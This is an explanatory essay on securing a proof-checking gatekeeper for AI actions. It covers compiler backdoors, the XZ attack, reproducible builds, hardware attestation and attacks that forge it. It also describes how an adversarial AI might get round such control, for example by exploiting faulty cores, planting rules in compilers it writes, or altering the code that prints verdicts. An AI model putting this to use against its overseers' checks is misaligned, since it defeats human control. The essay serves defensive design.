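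A checker accepts a proof only if thousands of comparisons all succeed, and a random wrong value will almost always make one of them fail. With an honest certificate, the error therefore usually just makes the gatekeeper block a safe action. But an AI that discovered which numbers a particular core gets wrong could try to get a false proof accepted by writing certificates that make the checker use those numbers. That is conjecture too, and the AI would need to learn a lot about one machine from the checker's verdicts alone.

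### Checking twice, and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to check every certificate on two machines and release the action only if both accept. As with two proof checkers, the probabilities multiply if the errors are independent. If hardware errors make each machine wrongly accept one bad certificate in a million, the probability that both accept a given bad certificate is 10⁻¹².

However, an error in either machine can now block a safe action. If there are three machines and two must accept, one faulty machine cannot block a safe action, and the chance of a wrong acceptance is still only about 3 × 10⁻¹².

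It is more reasonable to assume that bit flips on separate machines are independent than that soundness bugs in two proof checkers are. An AI can search a private copy of a checker for bugs and then use them on the real one. It can also study a model of memory chip in advance, but the weak cells are in different places on each chip, so it would still have to find them on the gatekeeper's machines. The machines should have processors and memory of different designs and run different checkers, because otherwise one design flaw or soundness bug could compromise them all.

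Checking a proof takes so much less computation than finding one that repeating the check on a second machine is practical for most uses. Other methods try to catch faulty cores by repeating only part of the work. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) validate a program's calculations in software, and *ITHICA* (2026) presents a method that checks individual instructions.

| Remedy | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
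| ECC | 12.5% more memory in a typical design; about 10% of speed on the Nvidia cards | Can miss three flips in one word |
| More frequent refreshing | 8.4% of speed at three times the normal rate, in the *Phoenix* tests | Gives an attacker less time but no guarantee |
| Target row refresh | Very little | Attackers have evaded it on DDR4, DDR5 and graphics memory |
| A counter for every row | Some speed, and new hardware | Missing from DDR5 systems now in use |
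| A second machine | The machine, and a wait for the slower verdict | Both machines may share a software bug |

Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC slows Nvidia cards. ECC is more useful if somebody acts on the errors it reports. Govindavajhala and Appel advised shutting a system down, or at least disabling untrusted programs, after several errors in a short time. A gatekeeper could do the same, but an AI able to cause errors could then keep it shut down. The attack in *GPUThor* forced an A6000 to reset about once an hour. Such interruptions matter wherever doing nothing is dangerous, as on a power grid.

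Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, recalls that the 2014 study considered seven remedies, including a cheap one that works by chance. Whenever a program opens a row, the controller occasionally refreshes a neighbour as well. There are no counters for decoys to fill, and anyone can calculate the protection. If each opening has a 1 in 2,000 chance of refreshing a given neighbour, the chance that the neighbour gets no refresh during 100,000 openings is

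(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²².

If bits in a newer chip can flip after only 10,000 openings, the chance rises to about 0.7%, which is far too high. The controller would have to refresh ten times as often to restore the original protection. The calculation therefore depends on an accurate measurement of how many openings a chip can withstand.

Omohundro would like to replace such measurements with proof. He suggests that a full solution to Rowhammer will probably need a formal model of the memory chip that includes its electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers might use the model to prove which access patterns are dangerous, then translate software into equivalent versions that provably never produce them. The translation would be easier for a gatekeeper than for a general-purpose computer, because only the checker and a few other fixed programs need it. But the proof would have to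 cover every certificate an AI could submit, since the certificate affects which memory the checker reads.

The physics is the harder part. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) compares existing physical models with experiments and finds that they do not explain all the measured flips. Researchers described a related effect, RowPress, only in 2023. It depends on how long a row stays open as well as how often it opens, so a proof that the number of openings stays below a limit would not have ruled it out.

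Even a complete physical model would need to match the chip in the machine. Cojocar and Leong explain that manufacturers scramble the order of rows, so consecutively numbered rows may not be neighbours, and that they replace defective rows with spares. These repairs differ between chips. To apply Omohundro's proof, a gatekeeper's builders would need an accurate record of how the factory made and repaired each chip they installed.

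## Building and delivering the gatekeeper: Thompson's compiler and the XZ backdoor

A proof about a proof checker gives no protection if the gatekeeper's machine runs a different program. Before the checker can run, someone has to compile its source code, package the result, send it to the operator and install it. An attacker who controls any of these steps can change the gatekeeper's verdicts without touching the source or its proof.

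### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the best-known attack of this kind in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). The attack depends on the common practice of writing a compiler in the language it compiles. Thompson's C compiler was written in C, so building a new version required an older one.

A compiled compiler can therefore contain information that no longer appears in its source. Thompson's harmless example was the vertical tab, a control character that programmers would write as \v. The compiler's source could not use \v until some compiler accepted it, so the programmer first entered the character's number, 11, and compiled once. The programmer could then replace the 11 with \v. The source now defined \v only as \v, but the number remained in the compiled compiler, which copied it into every later version.

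A hidden flaw can survive in the same way:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler processes the Unix login program, it inserts code that accepts a password known to the attacker.
2. The attacker adds a second rule. When the compiler processes its own source, it inserts both rules into the result. This requires code that can reproduce itself, which Thompson had shown how to write earlier in the lecture.
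3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source.

The login program now accepts a secret password, with "no trace in source anywhere". A suspicious user can recompile the compiler from its clean source, but only by using the corrupt compiler, which puts both rules back into the new copy.

The first rule could instead target a gatekeeper's checker, making the compiled version accept any certificate that contains a certain number. Keel's soundness theorem would still be true of Keel's source, and even the most careful reader would find nothing wrong in that source.

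Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the idea in 1974, in a security review of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that a bug made Thompson's compiler grow by one byte every time somebody recompiled it. The other group noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, perhaps without realising what it was. Wheeler warns against expecting later attackers to make the same mistake.

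Criminals have corrupted real development tools with less effort than Thompson's attack requires. In 2015, some iPhone app developers used a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. It added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps, by one security firm's estimate. The attackers did not need Thompson's second rule, because the developers used the corrupt tool directly.

### Compiling twice

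Recompiling with a different compiler does not by itself reveal a backdoor, because even two compilers without backdoors normally produce different machine code from the same source. In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, first published in 2005, Wheeler (2010) avoids this problem by compiling twice, an idea Henry Spencer had suggested in 1998.

Call the suspect compiler *A*, its published source *s*, and an unrelated compiler *T*. Suppose *A* translates "double this number" into a shift instruction, while *T* translates it into an instruction that adds the number to itself. Suppose also that *s* doubles a number somewhere. If *A* is corrupt, the tester will get these programs:

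| Program | Where it comes from | Its own code for doubling | Hidden rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | The supplier | Shift | Yes |
| Control | *A* compiles *s* | Shift | Yes |
| Stage 1 | *T* compiles *s* | Add | No |
| Stage 2 | The stage 1 program compiles *s* | Shift | No |

The control matches *A* exactly, which shows only that *A* can reproduce itself. The stage 1 program contains an "add" because *T* produced it. But it carries out the instructions in *s*, so when it compiles something, it translates doubling as a shift. The stage 2 program is therefore what an honest *A* would look like, down to the last bit. If *c*(*s*, *X*) is the result of compiling *s* with *X*, the test is whether

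*c*(*s*, *c*(*s*, *T*)) = *A*.

In this example it fails, because *A* contains two rules that the stage 2 program lacks. *A* cannot interfere, because neither stage runs it.

The test depends on these assumptions:

- *T*, the program that compares the results and the machines they run on contain no hidden rule that affects this particular test.
- *T* gives every construct in *s* the meaning that its authors intended.
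- The control and stage 2 use the same options, libraries and other settings.
- The compiler that *s* describes always gives the same output for the same input. A date stamped into the output would spoil the comparison.

The test works even if *T* contains back doors for many other programs. To defeat the test, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can choose *T* after the attack. Wheeler recommends a *T* that is older than *A* and comes from the original disks, because nobody is likely to have planted a rule about a compiler that did not yet exist. For a gatekeeper, that is a good reason to keep a compiler from before AI could write compilers. *T* can be very slow, and it only has to compile one program.

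Wheeler first demonstrated the method on a small C compiler called tcc. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, added a formal proof and tests on GCC and on a Lisp compiler that Wheeler had deliberately corrupted. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for building other software from scratch, later got identical results on three Linux distributions. But all three distributions used versions of GCC, so Wheeler thinks the results increase confidence only modestly.

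Passing the test shows that *A* matches *s*, but *s* could still contain a back door that nobody has noticed. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker adds a self-copying rule to the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. If version 2 compiles version 3, the rule survives, and a reader who checks only the source of versions 1 and 3 will miss it.

CakeML's compiler has a different defence against Thompson's attack. HOL4 derived the compiler's machine code as part of a theorem, so no earlier compiler could have passed a hidden rule on to it. However, a hidden rule in the compiler that built HOL4 could still make HOL4 accept a false equation about CakeML, or write out different bytes from those in the theorem. Such a rule would be much harder to write than Thompson's, and repeating the derivation on a copy of HOL4 built with an unrelated compiler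 would probably expose it. The theorem also does not cover what happens to the file afterwards, so somebody could still replace it on a download server. Wheeler likewise notes that a tester who uses a fully verified compiler as *T* also needs evidence that the program running is the one somebody proved correct.

### Reproducible builds and tiny seeds

Most users download programs already compiled and trust whoever built them. In the SolarWinds attack, disclosed in 2020, intruders inserted a back door into a company's software while its own systems were building it. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets exactly the same bits. Several organisations can then build a program independently and detect a corrupt build machine, because its output will differ from the others.

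Making a build reproducible is hard because build tools record the time, list files in varying order and store the names of local folders. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) traces the first known reproducible builds to Cygnus, which made GCC and other programming tools reproducible in the 1990s, though this became public only 25 years later. Bitcoin Core's developers made their program reproducible in 2011 to show that nobody had altered it to steal users' money, and the Tor Browser's developers did the same two years later.

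In May 2026 the Linux distribution Debian made reproducibility a requirement. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the project's software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing packages that have become less reproducible, from entering the next release. Among packages that work on any type of processor, 98.3% already passed, according to Sibaud (2026), in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*. OpenNET's *В Debian утверждена обязательная поддержка воспроизводимых сборок пакетов* gives only 75.7% for the testing version of Debian on x86-64 processors, mostly because about 21% of the packages failed to build. Only 3% built and came out different.

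Reproducibility varies widely across other software. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, cited a rate above 90% in February for more than 80,000 packages in Nix, another packaging system. It also described Oreofe Solarin's study of Docker images, the bundles companies often use to deliver server software. Of the images that built, 2.7% came out identical without special settings.

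Python also does badly on reproducible builds, which matters for gatekeepers like Moon and Varshney's that run as Python programs. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, says Python still has no defined way to make packages reproducible. In July, Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised work by Jens Dietrich and colleagues, who studied 12,180 popular releases. With one rebuilding tool, 15.4% of the rebuilt packages matched the published ones, and with another, 19.1% did. The researchers wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless, and it accepted most of the rebuilds that had equivalent source. This is useful for catching ordinary malware, but Wheeler warns that showing a difference is harmless is extremely difficult when an adversary may have designed it, so a gatekeeper's builders should insist on identical bits.

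They should also archive their tools. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. They succeeded with 83%, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% of the original set was still reproducible. Missing components caused most of the build failures.

Reproducible builds do not defeat Thompson's attack, because everyone who uses the same corrupt compiler gets the same corrupt program. The February report also describes a system by Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler processed a particular source. This saves others from repeating the build, but the proof would be valid even if the compiler were corrupt.

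A more thorough remedy is to build a compiler without relying on an existing one. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes how developers of the Guix distribution start from a 357-byte program, small enough for a person to check byte by byte. That program builds a minimal assembler, which builds a better assembler, and so on up to a modern C compiler. Laurent Huberdeau's compiler pnut instead starts from readable source and needs only a standard Unix command shell, which has many independent versions.

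People still have to read the source code at every step. They also have to trust the processor. Thompson thought a flaw in a processor's microcode, its built-in low-level instructions, would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler's comparison would work for hardware in principle, but nobody has an easy way to test whether two chips are identical. X-ray methods that image a whole chip without damaging it may eventually help.

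### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools used throughout Linux, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, traces how somebody using the name Jia Tan gradually took control. Tan sent a harmless first contribution in October 2021. The second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. In 2022 several people, probably invented, wrote to complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that long-term health problems had limited the work, and gave Tan more responsibility. By the end of that year Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release.

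Tan planted the backdoor in February 2024, in two parts. The larger part was machine code disguised as test data. Developers test compression tools on strange and damaged files, so nobody expected these files to be readable, and they did nothing by themselves. The smaller part was a few altered lines in a build script. Tan put these in the release package, from which distributions build xz, but not in the public repository, where people read the code. Maintainers often add generated files to a release package, so a difference between the two did not look suspicious.

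When Debian or Fedora built xz from the package, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to a library called liblzma. Both distributions had modified ssh, the remote login program, and the modified version loaded this library. The hidden code then replaced a function that ssh uses to check login keys. Anyone with the attacker's key could run any command on the machine without logging in.

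Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that ssh logins on a Debian test system were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a tool for finding memory errors was giving warnings. Freund traced both problems to liblzma and published the discovery on 29 March, five weeks after the first release containing the backdoor. By then it was in Debian's testing version, Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora 40. The day before Freund's announcement, Tan had asked Ubuntu to adopt the new release. Debian shut down its build system and rebuilt the machines in case the malicious code had spread to them.

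Most of the defences above would have missed this backdoor. The compiler had not been tampered with, so diverse double-compiling would have found nothing. xz builds reproducibly, so everyone who started from Tan's package would have produced the same backdoored library and agreed that it was correct.

Building from a seed led NixOS, a distribution based on Nix, to distribute the corrupt version of xz, although the backdoor stayed inactive there. Malka explains that NixOS usually takes source code straight from the public repository. But the tools that prepare the repository's version of xz depend on xz itself, so NixOS has to build xz before it has those tools. It therefore used the release package.

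Comparing the files in the xz package with those in the repository would have revealed the altered script, but also many legitimate differences. Malka proposes building xz from both and comparing the results. With the backdoor active, liblzma was 258 kilobytes when built from the package and 210 when built from the repository. But on an ordinary NixOS system the two builds were identical, because the script checked where it was running and did nothing. Malka had to change a setting to make the difference appear, so this test would have worked only on a system resembling the attacker's targets.

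Distributions have begun to check release packages. Debian's orig-check service, which Reproducible Builds (2025) announced in December, tries to regenerate each package from the project's public source. This would probably have exposed Tan's script, but it would not have helped if Tan had risked putting the script in the repository, where only a careful reader could have caught it.

A proof about xz's source code, like the one for lean-zip, would not have covered the build script. Proving the final machine code, as was done for xv6, would have been a much better defence, because the extra 48 kilobytes would have had no proof. But the backdoor targeted ssh, which loaded liblzma only through another library. A gatekeeper's builders would have to extend such a proof to every library the checker loads, or preferably build a checker that loads none.

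### When AI writes the gatekeeper's tools

Jia Tan needed 14 months to gain direct access to xz's code, but developers may give an AI agent that access on its first day. In the xv6 project, two researchers supervised agents that wrote over 12,000 lines of proof a day. AI agents also wrote most of Philipp's checkers and helped write Keel.

The proofs are the least worrying part, because a sound proof checker can verify them no matter who wrote them. The XZ backdoor was in a build script, test data and a release package, all of which proofs normally leave out. Philipp's experiment exposed the same weakness when an AI attacker altered the code that prints the verified checker's verdict and left the checker itself alone. People should therefore spend their limited reading time on whatever no proof covers, including short scripts that seem unimportant.

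Test data needs particular care because a proof checker's developers collect thousands of malformed certificates that, like Tan's damaged files, nobody can read. The developers can remove the danger by deleting all test data before they build the release. If they also build it once with the data present and the results differ, they have a reason to stop the release.

AI authorship weakens Wheeler's test, which needs two compilers that do not share a hidden rule. It is hard to be confident of that if the same AI model wrote both compilers or had access to the machines that built both. Using an archived compiler avoids the problem. So does choosing *T* at random from a large collection after the AI has finished its work, since the AI would then have to corrupt most of the collection in advance.

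Pop-up attacks also become easier when agents produce new versions faster than people can read them. Wheeler recommends running the test on every release, which takes only computer time. Version 3 would then fail, because the compiled program contains a rule that its source lacks. But version 2 would pass, because the rule is still in its source, and anything built with version 2 could be corrupt. Building each release from the seed and a fixed chain of reviewed programs stops the rule from spreading to later versions, because nothing from version 2 can get into version 3.

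Tegmark and Omohundro's rule is that an AI must not write the proof checker. The rule should also cover the seed, the build script and the program that compares two files, all of which can be short enough for a person to write. The compiler is harder because GCC has millions of lines of source, too many for anyone to review for one gatekeeper. A small compiler with a proof, such as CakeML's, is a better choice even if AI helped to write it, because people have to review its specification instead of its code.

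## Proving which software is running: attestation and cryptography

Reproducible builds let several organisations agree on the exact bits of a gatekeeper, but someone still has to check that the machine controlling the power grid is running those bits. A version number on its screen is no evidence, because a corrupted program can display any number. The usual solution is attestation, in which the hardware cryptographically signs a statement of which software it is running.

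### From measured boot to a signed report

Attestation uses two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, typically 256 bits long, and changing one byte of the file produces a completely different number. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot make one.

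Suppose a grid company's control room wants to check a gatekeeper at a distant substation:

1. **Measured boot.** When the machine starts, a small program that nobody can change computes the hash of the next program, the boot loader. It sends this hash, called a measurement, to a security chip and only then starts the boot loader. The boot loader measures the operating-system kernel in the same way, and the kernel measures the gatekeeper. The chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), keeps a running value *R* that software cannot set directly. Each new measurement *m* makes the chip replace *R* with hash(*R*, *m*).
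2. **Hardware key.** The chip holds a private key that never leaves it. The manufacturer has signed a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. **Signed report.** The control room sends a random number. The chip signs *R* together with that number.
4. **Verification.** The control room checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares *R* with the value that the approved software produces.

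A corrupted kernel cannot avoid detection by reporting a false measurement of itself, because the boot loader measured it before it ran. It would need a further measurement that changes *R* back to the approved value, and finding one is infeasible if the hash function is sound. The random number stops an attacker from replaying a report that the chip signed before the corruption.

The attestation report covers only what the machine loaded. It does not show that the software is correct, or that nobody has since taken control of it through a bug. A machine running Lean's proof kernel from June 2026 could produce a perfect report and still accept the disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The control room therefore needs a current list of approved versions, and has to remove a version as soon as somebody finds a soundness bug in it.

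Many cloud servers offer attestation for a protected area called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory to keep out the server's owner and operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that the processor can also sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. A gatekeeper in an enclave would no longer depend on the operating-system kernel for its isolation, but would depend on much more of the processor.

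### Governable AI

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gatekeeper designed around signatures and a TPM. In its example of a self-driving car, the AI runs on one device, and a separate controller is wired to the sensors, steering and brakes. The AI can send commands only to a program on the controller called the rule enforcement module. The module checks each command against fixed rules and passes it on, corrects it or replaces it with "do nothing". For example, if the AI commands too sharp a turn, the module reduces the angle to the maximum allowed at the car's speed.

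One private key signs the module and another signs the rules. Each key is generated inside a USB device that cannot export it. The signing computers stay offline, and their owners can keep them switched off between uses. The controller runs the module only if the module's signature is valid, and the module loads only rules that have a valid signature. A new set of rules can require signatures from several people, such as a majority of a parliament.

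Wang and colleagues assume that the AI wants a catastrophe, knows the source code of every component and has "infinite intelligence". They argue that cryptographic guarantees hold "regardless of an adversary's intelligence level", as long as the underlying mathematical assumptions remain valid and nobody leaks the secret keys. They say the only attack left is to try every key. If each of 8 billion people had a 128-core processor that tested one key per core in every clock cycle, finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years on average.

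Wang and colleagues also offer a nine-step formal proof that the controller runs the module and rules that people signed, and therefore that every command it releases is acceptable. The proof assumes that two different files never have the same hash. No real hash function satisfies this, because there are infinitely many possible files and only 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit hashes. They acknowledge a negligible chance of a match, but their formula rules one out. The standard repair is to assume only that nobody can find two such files in a feasible time. The proof also assumes that every signature was made with a private key, so it doesn't cover a forger who computes a valid signature without one.

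The operating system is a more practical problem. The prototype runs on Linux, which Wang and colleagues consider protected once its signature has been checked. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered Linux, but an AI that knew every Linux vulnerability could still exploit one by sending the controller a malformed message after startup. Measured boot would record nothing unusual. A verified kernel such as seL4 would be a much better foundation.

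In small-scale experiments, GPT-4o-mini planned routes across maps, succeeding 90% of the time on a 3 × 3 grid but only 10% on a 7 × 7 grid. When the module rejected illegal moves and requested new ones, the model always succeeded. The controller also refused to run an altered module or read altered rules. These tests show that the parts work together, but they did not include a determined attempt to break the system.

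### Forged reports from Intel and AMD servers

Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks. That is reasonable if a company wants to know whether its own AI has replaced the gatekeeper, since the company can restrict physical access to the hardware. It is much less reasonable if a regulator wants to know whether the company is running a gatekeeper at all, because the company could tamper with the hardware itself. Enclaves are meant for this second situation, but since 2025 researchers have repeatedly defeated their attestation.

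The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that somebody inserts between the processor and a memory module. In autumn 2025 researchers published three:

- **Battering RAM** used a board costing less than 50 euros to reach protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, says that it can leave no trace.
- **WireTap** only listened to the memory traffic. Its equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and it extracted an SGX attestation key. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* gives the time as 45 minutes.
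- **TEE.fail** extended the listening attack from DDR4 memory to the newer DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, again spent less than $1,000, on second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker also has to modify the operating-system kernel.

Observing encrypted memory traffic can reveal a key because the encryption in these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. To sign a report, the processor fills a table with numbers, then uses successive pieces of a secret number to choose which entries to read. If the table has four entries, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, an attacker who has seen the encrypted form of each can recognise the third when the processor reads it, and so learn that the next two secret bits are 10. With enough of these bits, the attacker can calculate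 the private key. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation.

The key came from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated fully trusted and up to date. With it, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report about any software on any computer, even if the software wasn't running there. They also presented another computer's Nvidia graphics processor attestation as their own. A dishonest operator could do the same after removing the gatekeeper. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This is serious, but it does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD's reports.

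De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged an attestation report without stealing a key. They needed $159 of parts, one brief visit to the server and control of its software. Their board makes the memory discard chosen writes, so the processor reads old data instead of new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the encryption has no way to show that it is out of date. They used this to replace the recorded measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one, and Intel's firmware then signed the false report. The forgery worked even in the stronger memory mode that Intel had suggested as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

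Other attacks need no physical access. AMD's processors have a security coprocessor that sets up a table of which virtual machine owns which memory. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) rerouted messages inside the chip so that this setup appeared to succeed when it had not. They could then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. A later attack by the same group, *Mior* (2026), gets a similar result by redirecting the coprocessor's reads and writes from memory to a device the attacker controls. Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that Mior requires control of both the BIOS, the machine's start-up software, and the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines.

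| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Under €50 | Put Intel SGX keys within reach |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel SGX key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus a modified kernel | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key that can sign SGX and TDX reports |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Forged AMD reports |
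| DDRop (2026) | One visit, plus control of the host's software | $159 | Forged an Intel TDX report |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | None | Forged AMD reports |

The manufacturers responded differently to physical and software attacks. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that physical attacks were outside the protection it had promised in 2021, and declined to list them as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave similar answers about DDRop. But AMD treated the software attacks as flaws to repair. The Hacker News (2026) reports firmware for Mior dated 12 August and an update for server makers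 planned for December.

None of these attacks targeted the TPM in *Governable AI*, and an AI confined to a separate device would have to take over the controller's start-up software before it could try anything like Mior. But Wang and colleagues include software attacks on hardware in their threat model and argue that the trusted platform can protect itself against them, which AMD had also intended its coprocessor to do.

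Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from particular processors in places known to be secure. This suits gatekeepers, since a grid company has few of them and knows where they are. The restriction would also help with a separate weakness that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found in how programs combine attestation with encrypted connections. A client can check a report from a genuine machine and still send its data to a different, compromised one. The team tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*.

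Even a report from the right machine shows only that a gatekeeper is running there. The operator could leave it running and connect the AI to the power lines by another route. The switches should therefore refuse any command that the gatekeeper has not signed.

### Detecting tampering and erasing keys

If the key has to be kept in a building that strangers might enter, the hardware can at least destroy it when someone tampers with the device. Tegmark and Omohundro propose devices with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A formal contract would specify which readings make a device warn the rest of its network and which make it erase its keys, a step called zeroisation. Fuses could also disable the hardware. In a biological laboratory, the same trigger might destroy dangerous material.

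A sealed case of this kind would have made all the interposer attacks harder, because each required someone to reach the memory slots. Once the key was gone, the machine could not sign another report, and the control room would notice. The case would not help if someone had planted the board before the factory sealed it, and De Meulemeester and colleagues mention tampering during delivery as a possible route of attack. It would also not help if the control room accepted reports from any genuine chip, because an attacker could use a key stolen from another machine.

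Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that erasure also gives an attacker a way to shut the device down. An AI might overheat the machine by submitting certificates that take a lot of work to check. A work budget like Keel's would limit this, but the grid would still need a backup controller that did not depend on the erased key.

Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but that goal is distant. Researchers still cannot fully explain how bits flip in an ordinary memory chip, and in 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cited SGX as an example of secure hardware already on sale.

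### A proof from an unproved assumption

Physically protecting a private key doesn't help if an AI can calculate it from the public key. RSA, a widely used signature method, is designed to prevent this. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the owner calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can calculate 16³ = 4,096 and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the number that was signed, so the signature is valid.

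The secret is safe only if nobody can factor 33. Anyone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then find a number, 7, that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. In RSA-3072, one of the methods Wang and colleagues name, the number to factor has about 925 digits, and no published method can factor it in a feasible time.

Cryptographers usually prove that if somebody can forge a signature efficiently, then somebody can solve some problem *X* efficiently. Forgery is therefore infeasible if *X* is hard. Nobody has proved that *X* is hard for any widely used signature method, and a proof that factoring is hard would also settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. People believe these assumptions mainly because many able mathematicians have failed to refute them. That evidence can mislead, as it did for the Exponential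 Time Hypothesis, another hardness assumption, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026.

Wang and colleagues are therefore wrong that even an infinitely intelligent AI could do no better than try every key. A public key determines its private key, so an adversary with unlimited computing power can find it. If the adversary's computing power is limited, its intelligence matters a great deal, because it may find a shortcut. Shortcuts already exist for the other two methods they name, Ed25519 and ECDSA, which use elliptic curves. The best known general attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. At one step per clock cycle, the 8 billion people in their estimate would need about 3.5 billion years. That is still impractically long, but it is shorter than their estimate by a factor of about 10³⁸. A large quantum computer could break all three methods much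 faster.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They say that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. They told the US government first, and they have brought forward their own systems' move to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

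According to the joint statement, the US government had already referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the US National Security Agency that week urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national-security systems to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The agency cited recent progress in cryptographic and mathematical research.

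Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency also asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. According to the joint statement, slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether *Governable AI* meets its own first condition. If one of its signature methods is among those affected, a gatekeeper built to the 2025 design has been weak since it was installed, and no test available at the time would have shown this. OpenAI and Anthropic write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This is a sound rule for comparing algorithms, but years of failed attempts by people are weak evidence about what a much better mathematician could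 do.

### Replacing the algorithms in a deployed gatekeeper

The obvious response is to move to the post-quantum standards. In a design like Wang and colleagues', that means replacing the key used to check the module at start-up, the key inside the module used to check the rules, both USB signing devices, the TPM's attestation key, and the manufacturer's certificate for that key. The control room's software and any switch that checks the gatekeeper's signature also have to change.

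The owner has to do this before anybody can forge the old signatures. The controller uses the old method to check the signature on a new module, so after a break it could not distinguish a real update from a forged one. A technician would then have to visit every machine. Some machines have their first start-up program or its key fixed in read-only memory, and those need new hardware.

During the change from an old signature method to a new one, the safest rule is to require both signatures, since a forger would have to break both methods. Accepting either one would make the gatekeeper only as strong as the weaker method. The machine also has to refuse older versions of its own software, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall one that still accepts the old signatures. Wang and colleagues' module already checks the version number when it receives new rules.

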